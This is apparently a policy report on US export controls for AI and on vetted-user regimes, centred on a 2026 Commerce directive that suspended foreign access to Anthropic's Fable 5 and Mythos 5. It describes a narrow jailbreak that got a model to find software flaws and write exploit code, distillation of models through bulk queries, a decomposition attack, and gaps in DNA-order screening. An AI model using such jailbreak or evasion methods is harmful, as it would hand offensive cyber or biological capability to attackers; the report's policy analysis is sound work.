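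The Malaysian company in the example might have applied for a national approval, but the November 2026 rule abolished the data-centre version of the programme, though the general version remains. The same rule kept a similar measure for the United Arab Emirates, a licence exemption for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

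### The AI Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

The data-centre approvals became part of a much larger plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send high-end AI chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners would have faced few restrictions. Most other countries could have bought limited quantities, or more through approved data centres. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, would have been largely shut out.

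The rule also created the first export controls on AI model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). A new list entry, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time, unless the weights were openly published. Developers would have needed a licence to send covered weights abroad unless an exception applied, as it did for many transfers by companies from the closest partners. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a model below the threshold could be more dangerous if used for cyberattacks and still not be covered.

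Nvidia and other companies opposed the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with most of it, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". But BIS did not formally remove the rule, and the entry for model weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. It was still there at the time of the June 2026 action against Anthropic.

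The November 2026 rule finally deleted it and, for chips, replaced the worldwide licence requirement with the narrower controls in the Malaysian example: a list of countries, a ban on unlicensed sales to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries wherever they operate, and the new control on data centres. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, an unusual arrangement that WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

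China can still buy some advanced chips. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing export applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a supplier can ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it sells for use in the United States. The recipient must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

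No entry on the US control list now covers model weights as such, so unpublished weights would normally be classed as EAR99 unless the model falls under another entry, such as those for intrusion software. A US developer could usually send EAR99 weights to a partner in Japan without a licence, although the rules on embargoed countries, banned recipients and prohibited uses would still apply. The chips that run the model are much less dangerous, but exporting them may require a licence for dozens of countries.

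BIS can close this gap for one developer by sending an "is informed" letter, or for all developers by returning weights to the list. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS has not yet classified permanently. BIS would have to publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so developers could check their own models before release.

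## Whether using a hosted AI model counts as an export

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had not sent either model abroad. Customers sent prompts and received answers, but the weights stayed on servers they couldn't access. If answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, the US government can decide which foreigners may use any American AI service. Otherwise, export law controls the copying of a model but mostly not its use. No court has settled the question, because the department withdrew the order 18 days later.

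### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, but the restricted Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the public Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the US government, the UK's AISI and several private organisations helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities, but Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks were likely.

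By Friday the government knew of one such technique. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had used the technique to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

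Accounts differ about what happened next. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that officials had asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak. The Decoder had earlier reported that officials raised no objection when Anthropic announced the release, which is compatible with Sacks's account if the request came after Amazon's finding.

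In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times (2026). The licence requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic said he gave no specifics.

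Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq, and no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but a Canadian engineer in Seattle may share an office network and a company account with American colleagues. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

Even a nationality check at sign-in would have missed some users. Companies build AI models into their own tools, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a foreign employee could use Fable through such a tool without opening Claude. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, which Mondaq interprets as a response to the directive. This information might allow the company to obey a similar order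 without cutting off Americans, but customers would have to prove their citizenship to use Claude.

### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had assessed the risk of diversion, in which someone other than the approved user obtains the model.

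The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for the next few days approved organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the public couldn't use Fable 5. This is easier to understand if the department cared mainly about who had access. Officials could list the users of Mythos 5 in an annex, but Anthropic put Fable 5's potential users in the hundreds of millions.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who represented a company suing over the order, lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.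 He set no criteria for that decision and offered no hearing or appeal.

The Decoder reported that access to Mythos 5 was at first still limited to the approved US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated access for Glasswing's other members, including its foreign partners. The formal controls had ended, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about who could use the model.

The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also stops more harmless coding and debugging work than before. The 99% figure covers one technique, so it is weak evidence of how Fable would resist a different one.

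CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the new safeguards before the controls were lifted, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old safeguards too and agreed that they were all "extraordinarily strong". If the company's summary of their opinion is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards Fable had when the department forced it offline.

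### The government's argument

The administration never had to defend the order before a judge, so its full reasoning is not on record. The letter's wording and the two laws it relied on suggest an argument with three premises:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are items that export law covers.
2. Anthropic exports or releases a model when it lets a foreign person send prompts and receive answers.
3. The risk that foreign military intelligence will get the models justifies a licence requirement for every foreign person in every country.

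If all three are true, Commerce could require a licence before any foreign person used either model.

One of the two laws, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence because an item may be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries. The other, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

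Nobody seriously disputes that Commerce can send a private "is informed" letter to one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has done so fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment, usually over sales to specific buyers in China. But a letter covering every foreign national in the world had no precedent.

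### Whether the model is a controlled item

Weights fit export law most easily because they are a file that someone can copy and send. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, makes this point in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), which he wrote before the letter became public. But a control on weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

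Lutnick's letter named the models and not their weights. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The Export Control Reform Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item. The EAR's definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but that was well before systems like Fable existed.

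The government has a fairly good reply. Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR, even if it is not on the control list, and the EAR cover nearly everything in the United States. A model's weights and code are at least software or technology on American computers. Commerce can therefore probably show that Anthropic holds a covered item, but it must also show that customers receive that item.

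Another objection is that Fable 5 was already public. Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published software from the regulations, and Harvard Law Review describes this as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid them. The difficulty is that Anthropic's customers got answers from a service, but no copy of the software that they could run or pass on.

The exception may still be useful as a fallback. If Commerce insists that every answer transfers part of the model, then Anthropic was already transferring Fable 5 to anyone who signed up, which makes it harder to deny that the company had published it. This argument wouldn't help with Mythos 5, because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners.

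### Whether answering a prompt releases the model

Most of the legal doubt is about what a user receives. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws on technology transfer to cover mere use.

BIS had considered a similar question for cloud services in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, BIS has consistently held that remote access to software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. For example, an architect in Lyon who uses a design program on a server in Virginia receives a drawing but not the program. The three opinions were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote about them at the end of June.

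BIS can change its advice, and AI models may be a good reason to do so, since users can learn far more from a model's answers than from a design program's drawings. But companies across the industry had relied on the opinions. In the letter, BIS departed from them for one company, with immediate effect, and didn't explain why its old reasoning no longer applied.

A further problem is that, under a rule BIS adopted in 2016, a release has to reveal the technology. BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily enough, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release. Harvard Law Review applies this to Fable, whose users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

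The government's position is even weaker for foreign nationals inside the United States. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, so an American company can give a visiting French researcher a compiled program on a disk without making a deemed export. It is hard to see why letting her send questions to a program she never receives would be one. The exclusion doesn't help users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export.

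The government would probably reply that people can copy a model through its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting its models' capabilities this way. On this view, sending enough answers abroad amounts to transferring the model.

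Harvard Law Review compares giving someone access to a hosted model with sharing object code. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, slowly and imperfectly, but BIS doesn't treat giving someone object code in the United States as a release of the source code. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation is a reason to worry, but it shouldn't make access to a model count as a release.

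Distillation is also a weak justification for Lutnick's order. It requires queries in bulk, so it could justify limits on volume or closer checks on large customers, but hardly a licence requirement for someone abroad who asks one question. A distilled model learns to imitate the original's answers but doesn't receive its weights. And since Fable's classifiers block most cyber requests, someone trying to copy its hacking skills would first need a jailbreak that worked many thousands of times without Anthropic noticing. Mythos 5 would be a better target, but it had far fewer users, and Anthropic had chosen them.

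Some lawyers treated the question as simple when they described the order to clients. Steptoe said that once a model is under export control, providing it to a foreigner abroad is an export, and giving a foreigner access to it in the United States is a deemed export. This was sensible advice for a company facing penalties that week, but as a legal argument it assumes that giving someone access to a hosted model is the same as providing the model, which is the point in dispute.

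The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Treasury uses for sanctions, would have given Commerce an even weaker legal basis than the law it chose, according to Harvard Law Review. The act does extend to some services, and the sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. But it also bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and a court might decide that Fable's answers qualify.

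### When a single answer may be an export

Rozenshtein suggests that the government could avoid this problem by asking whether an individual answer is controlled technology, rather than whether the user receives the model. The EAR's definition covers information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. The user clearly receives any such information in an answer, so there is no need to argue about release.

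Existing controls on technology for developing intrusion software could apply to a hosted model's answers. An engineer in Texas might need a licence to email unpublished instructions for developing such software to someone abroad, and there is no obvious reason why the result should differ when a model writes the instructions. A finished exploit might fall outside these controls, because they do not cover intrusion software itself. They also exempt technology exchanged to get a flaw fixed. Whether an answer needed a licence would therefore depend on what it contained, who received it and why.

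This makes the theory plausible for a small class of answers, but it doesn't fit the June directive well. Lutnick restricted two models without naming particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs would help someone make. Harvard Law Review adds that future answers don't exist yet, so access to the model gives at most potential access to them, which BIS has said is not a release.

To justify banning all of the model's answers because some are dangerous, Commerce would have to argue that the ban is preventive, because if Anthropic's filters can't reliably block the controlled answers, the only sure way to block them is to keep the model from answering at all. Rozenshtein accepts that this argument could support a blanket order, but only if the filters really were inadequate, a factual question on which the two sides disagreed.

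### Whether the risk justifies a worldwide rule

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to restrict everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Canadians and Japanese. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds that applied regardless of the user's country and the intended use.

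The government can answer that a rule naming only China and Russia would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer could use an account registered in Singapore. Semafor reports that US officials worried that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the concern some factual basis.

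But nearly any export could reach China through a third country. BIS normally deals with this by restricting risky recipients and requiring exporters to investigate warning signs, as in the Malaysian chip sale. A nationality rule also leaves a large gap, since the same officer could use an account an American opened for him.

The power to set interim controls better supports a broad rule, because neither law-firm nor law-review analysis describes it as limited to the same short list of countries. But it is still a power over exports, so it can't make a worldwide rule lawful if using a hosted model isn't an export.

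Accounts differ on how much danger the jailbreak revealed. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic tested Amazon's examples on other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. If Anthropic's comparison is right, foreign intelligence services could still get nearly everything this jailbreak offered from other models after Fable was cut off.

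Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. The scale could also give officials a threshold for intervening, which they didn't have in June.

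The better argument for the order is that a worse jailbreak could follow this one. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so only its filters keep the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic itself expects that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who learned that outsiders had got past the filters within days of launch could reasonably have wanted to act before that happened. One official told Axios that the models needed to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government's own systems were hardened.

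That would be a good reason for a short pause. It is a weaker reason for a rule about foreigners, since American criminals can also attack unpatched systems. The order stopped them too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI makes such assessments for the department. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, did not formally review the letter, and Kessler said the law didn't require them to. He also told lawmakers that companies now knew that if they didn't follow the process in the June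 executive order, BIS had tools to limit the spread of models.

### Four acts compared

Much of the confusion comes from treating different acts as the same. The table compares four of those acts under the ordinary rules and under the directive.

| Act | What the foreign person gets | Ordinary rules | June directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending unpublished weights abroad | A copy that runs without the developer | An export; whether it needs a licence depends on the item, destination, recipient and use | Licence required |
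| Hosted use from abroad | Answers | Not an export, according to BIS's cloud opinions | Licence required |
| Hosted use by a foreign national in the United States | Answers | Not a deemed export unless it releases controlled technology or source code | Licence required |
| One dangerous answer | Specific information | Possibly an export, if the information is controlled and unpublished | No separate rule |

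Sending model weights abroad is the only act that is clearly an export, and it is also the most dangerous. Yet it often needs no licence now that the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights is gone. A developer can usually send weights to a partner in Japan without a licence, whereas under the June directive Anthropic would have needed one before a student in Osaka could ask Fable for help with an essay.

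Hosted use inside the United States produces odd results because access depends on immigration status. A German living in Boston as a permanent resident is not a foreign person under these rules, so she could have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to identify her. A German colleague on a work visa could not have, even if both asked the same question in the same office and got the same answer.

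A dangerous answer raises the same legal issue whichever model writes it, so a control on answers would apply to a small, cheap model as much as to Fable, and would not restrict most uses of either. But it would be very hard to run, because the provider would have to assess each answer's content and its reader's location and nationality before sending it.

It is also unclear who the exporter is when a customer builds a model into its own product. The developer runs the model, but the customer may be the only one who knows who is using it. Tech Policy Press reports that many developers argue the duties should therefore fall mainly on users and those who pass access on. It also found that neither companies nor officials know how far each party's responsibility extends.

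BIS's later rule on data centres restricts some remote use, but only by controlling the chips, which physically leave the United States. It doesn't address whether a model's answer counts as an export.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue, but one of its customers went to court. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with staff in Canada, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction to stop officials enforcing it while the case was pending.

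Legion had a contract to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers act, and that Fable and its answers were informational materials. The informational-materials claim depends on the emergency-powers act, which Commerce had not cited in its letter, so Legion's objection based on the meaning of "export" was probably stronger.

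The judge never ruled on these arguments. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirmed at the end of July. Another company could bring the same arguments if Commerce reimposed the requirement, but it would have to file quickly, since the first order lasted 18 days and Legion took 11 days to file.

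### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had begun to consider remote access before Anthropic launched either model. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could require licences for remote access to controlled items as well as for their export. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill's definition of remote access includes a foreign person reaching an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection such as the internet, according to Congress Docket's summary, *Remote Access Security Act*.

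Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as evidence that BIS doesn't already have this power, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write an agency's existing power into law to settle a dispute about it, and a vote in one chamber doesn't change the meaning of a law that Congress passed in 2018. The cloud opinions are better evidence because they record how BIS itself understood the rules.

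If the bill became law, the government would no longer need to argue that answering a prompt releases the model, but it would still have to show that the model was a controlled item. Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026) describes the licence requirement as applying to foreign entities' remote access to such items, so Commerce would probably have to add models to its control list or send another letter.

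The Senate received the bill in January and referred it to its Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. The House bill was still in committee in August, according to Policy Soup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

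## Vetted-user rules in biology, satellite imagery and software security

Vetted-user rules start with the person or company that wants access, whereas export controls start with an item and its destination. Vetting users is closer to what AI developers do when they approve a customer. Four sets of these rules have been in place long enough to show their weaknesses. They cover laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens, customers who order synthetic DNA, companies that photograph the Earth from orbit, and security firms that learn about flaws in Microsoft's software before the public does.

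### Dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program decides who in the United States may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and botulinum toxin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service run it. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly keep a listed pathogen without registering, whereas someone who misuses an approved AI account may only have broken a contract.

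The programme vets both the laboratory and the people in it. Each laboratory appoints a Responsible Official, who applies on behalf of everyone who needs access. Each of those people also sends the FBI a form with two fingerprint cards. According to the FBI's instructions, a local police agency has to take the prints, usually for a fee.

An FBI unit called the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group then searches electronic records. It is looking for "statutory restrictors", the grounds for exclusion that Congress wrote into law, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. These include serious criminal convictions, being a fugitive and unlawful drug use. The programme grants or refuses access based on the result, according to its *Security Risk Assessments*.

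The FBI's records check can rule out people with a disqualifying past, but it can't show what an applicant intends to do. The laboratory fills part of that gap by confirming that the applicant has a legitimate need for access. The FBI has no commercial reason to approve or refuse anyone.

Approved laboratories have continuing duties. The Responsible Official must arrange an annual inspection of all registered areas where staff store or use the agents, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official User Manual*. Government inspectors also visit. The laboratory must have an incident response plan and report any release immediately. Most reported releases are possible workplace exposures that make nobody ill, according to the programme's *Compliance Infographics*, so the programme learns of many problems while they are still minor.

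When inspectors find violations, they can offer the laboratory a voluntary corrective action plan, watch it more closely or inspect it again. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* adds that they can refer cases for civil penalties or to the FBI. The programme can also suspend or revoke a registration. An individual's approval lasts for three years at most, and the Responsible Official must tell the programme immediately when someone's access ends. An AI developer also relies on the employer to remove a worker who leaves, but a registered laboratory has a legal duty to report the change, and the worker's approval eventually expires even if the laboratory forgets.

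One of the programme's worst failures happened at the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where the staff had been vetted. In 2015 a private laboratory found that a sample of supposedly dead anthrax from Dugway was still alive. A Defense Department review that July found that Dugway had sent live spores to at least 86 laboratories in the United States and abroad over about a decade. Its staff had irradiated the spores to kill them and then tested for survivors, but neither step was reliable. Once the staff had recorded a batch as dead, they no longer treated it as a select agent and could send it to laboratories that had no approval to hold live anthrax.

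Checking the recipients' backgrounds more thoroughly would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in deciding what to control. Anthropic made a similar decision when it relied on filters to make Fable 5 safe for the public. If the filters fail, people who have not been vetted can use a restricted capability.

### Synthetic DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order from a sequence a customer sends, and ship it by post. Researchers use this DNA constantly, but someone could also try to order parts of a pathogen and assemble them, without having to get a sample from a registered laboratory.

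Screening therefore has two parts. In sequence screening, the company compares the order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins. In customer screening, it checks who the buyer is and, if the order looks worrying, why they need it. Customer screening matters because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order some of the same sequences that an attacker might order.

The US government published voluntary guidance on this in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI then tied screening to federal money. Under the framework that followed in April 2024, scientists with federal life sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the screening rules, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis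 Screening* explains. (ASPR is the federal health department's preparedness office, and OSTP is the White House science office that wrote the framework.)

Suppliers had to attest that they screened customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders to the FBI, kept records and met basic information security requirements, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. The government was regulating suppliers through their customers, which works well if most of the market depends on federal grants, but a buyer with private money could still use a supplier that didn't screen. A supplier can refuse an order from a customer it distrusts, but the customer can then try another company.

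The framework's status has been uncertain since 2025. President Trump rescinded Biden's order that January, and in May he signed a new one that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP that more than 400 days had passed and it was still unclear whether a new version existed. In September the government's web page still had a notice that the new framework would be posted once it was available. Responsible companies can still screen, but the missed deadline leaves buyers and suppliers unsure what the government expects of them.

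There is also evidence of gaps in the screening. In a test approved by the FBI, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers, and reported in 2024 that 36 had shipped the order. The fragments were not dangerous as supplied, but the result is worrying because only the suppliers could have stopped a real attacker at that stage.

*Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that suppliers' self-attestation allowed dangerous gaps, and calls for outside auditors to test suppliers with both suspicious sequences and suspicious customers. *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025), written for a research consortium, makes a narrower proposal. Federally funded buyers would have to use suppliers that had passed an outside assessment of their sequence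 screening by 1 January 2026. No new framework was in place by that date.

Outside tests of sequence screening are fairly easy to design, because the tester can order a known sequence and see whether it arrives. Customer screening, which most AI access programmes rely on heavily, is harder to test because a legitimate customer may have an unusual address or a new company.

An attacker can also split an order among several suppliers so that each sees only a harmless fragment. Wybitul's decomposition attack on a model works the same way. If suppliers keep records, these can help investigators reconstruct the order later. An open letter of 3 June 2026 asked Congress to make both screening and recordkeeping mandatory. Its signatories include life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials (GEN, *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis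 screening and recordkeeping*, 2026).

### Satellite imagery

A company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, to operate an imaging satellite from the United States. NOAA vets the company but has no general process for approving its customers, so in peacetime the company mostly decides who can buy its images.

Since 2020 the conditions on a licence have depended on whether buyers can already get comparable pictures elsewhere. eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) defines three tiers:

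- **Tier 1:** someone outside the US licensing system, such as a foreign company, already offers substantially the same data.
- **Tier 2:** only other US-licensed operators offer it.
- **Tier 3:** nobody offers it.

"Substantially the same" means that one product could replace the other on the market. NOAA compares the level of detail, the range of light the camera records, how often it photographs the same place and several other technical factors. Private buyers must also be able to get the data readily and consistently, so images that only a foreign military has don't count.

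Applicants for a NOAA satellite imaging license describe their owners, cameras, orbits and ground stations. The agency normally has 60 days to decide, and presumes that applicants will follow the rules unless NOAA has specific, credible evidence to the contrary. For their upper tiers, Anthropic and OpenAI instead require applicants to prove that they deserve access.

Every licensed operator must certify each year that the facts in its licence are still accurate, get approval before changing any of them, and allow inspections at 48 hours' notice. Operators in Tiers 2 and 3 must also obey limited-operations directives, which are orders to temporarily stop collecting or distributing certain images. The Commerce Department issues these directives when the Secretary of Defense or State decides they are necessary. The Defense and State Departments can also ask for further temporary conditions on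 Tier 3 systems. Each condition lasts a year from the first usable images, and NOAA can extend it twice. It ends after three years unless one of the two secretaries personally asks for more time.

The reasoning is that stopping an American company from selling a picture does little good if a French company already sells one like it. NOAA updates the tier thresholds at least quarterly to keep up with the market, and it invites companies to send examples of comparable foreign data, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Tier Categorization*. NOAA can move a system to a less restrictive tier on its own initiative, but a system moves to a stricter tier only if the operator asks to change the system.

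The time limits have worked at least once. On 19 July 2023, NOAA removed 39 temporary conditions from Tier 3 licences. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* said the conditions had prevented companies from offering their satellites' full capabilities to the public. A Commerce official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the Defense Department had not made a compelling case for keeping them. Under rules with no expiry date, the companies would probably have had to make the case for removing them.

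Mass firings at NOAA in February 2025 removed the licensing office staff who did this work. Licence holders then received an email saying that no senior staff remained and that the agency's lawyers would handle all correspondence. Breaking Defense's *Firings sap NOAA office responsible for licensing remote sensing satellite firms* (2025) describes this as essentially a shutdown of the unit. Quarterly reviews and 60-day decisions protect applicants only if the office has staff to carry them out.

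### The Iran imagery request

Officials handled a larger test in 2026 outside the tier system. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Within two weeks Planet Labs, an American company that photographs most of the Earth's land every day, was delaying new images of the region by 14 days. The company said at the time that this was its own decision, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

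On 4 April Planet told customers that it would withhold the images indefinitely. It said the US government had asked all imagery providers to do so voluntarily. Planet would still release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Its competitor Vantor said the government had not contacted it, but it was already limiting who could order new images of areas where US and allied forces were operating. During a conflict, then, satellite companies themselves run something much like an access tier.

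The government has never formally used its power to order a satellite company to withhold images, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). A formal order would have had to be temporary and could not have applied to Tier 1 operators. The 2020 changes also came with assurances that any restriction would cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. A request has none of these limits, because a company can agree to whatever officials ask for.

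The GPT-5.6 preview raised the same issue. Bill Greer, a former employee of what is now Vantor, told the BBC that there is very little difference between voluntary and involuntary when a company's largest customer is also the government that regulates it. Antena 3's *Orientul Mijlociu, „în beznă” după ce o firmă americana a restricționat imaginile* reported the interview in Romanian.

There was a good argument for delaying the release of satellite images, because Iran might have used new ones to aim missiles at American bases. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, told the Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay was enough to prevent this and that he wasn't sure an indefinite hold would add anything. Troops and aircraft move, so old images of them lose most of their military value.

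Iran also had other sources of satellite images. It published its own, and several outlets reported that it was getting more from China. *Washington Post* reporters checked the Iranian images against European ones and older Planet ones, and found damage to 217 structures at 15 US military sites. The restriction therefore appears to have hindered journalists and aid groups more than the Iranian military. But the substitutes were not as good as Planet's daily coverage, and some reporters said they had to abandon stories.

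By July, Planet had restored images of nearly 800 sites in Iran. Most restrictions on images of Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza remained, according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site that relayed the BBC's reporting.

### Early warning of software flaws

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) is the most similar of these regimes to the AI developers' access restrictions. A private company runs it, it restricts access to knowledge about software flaws, and partners move up through tiers.

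Microsoft usually releases its security fixes on the second Tuesday of the month. Attackers can then compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and attack computers whose owners haven't installed the fix. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security firms details of the flaws a little earlier, so that their products can block such attacks from the day the fix is released.

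To join, a firm must sell security products that protect Microsoft's customers, build its own defences from the information, sign a confidentiality agreement and show that it can keep the data safe. It must also disclose any obligation to report flaws to someone else. Microsoft excludes firms that create or sell tools for attacking networks, and names penetration-testing tools as an example. This rule would exclude many of the companies that OpenAI's Daybreak Red and Anthropic's Red Team Access are meant to serve.

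The earlier a partner gets the information, the more Microsoft expects of it:

| Tier | Notice before the fixes come out | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Firms whose national laws require them to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Other new partners |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced partners that share threat data and use the information well |
| Validate | By invitation | Trusted partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

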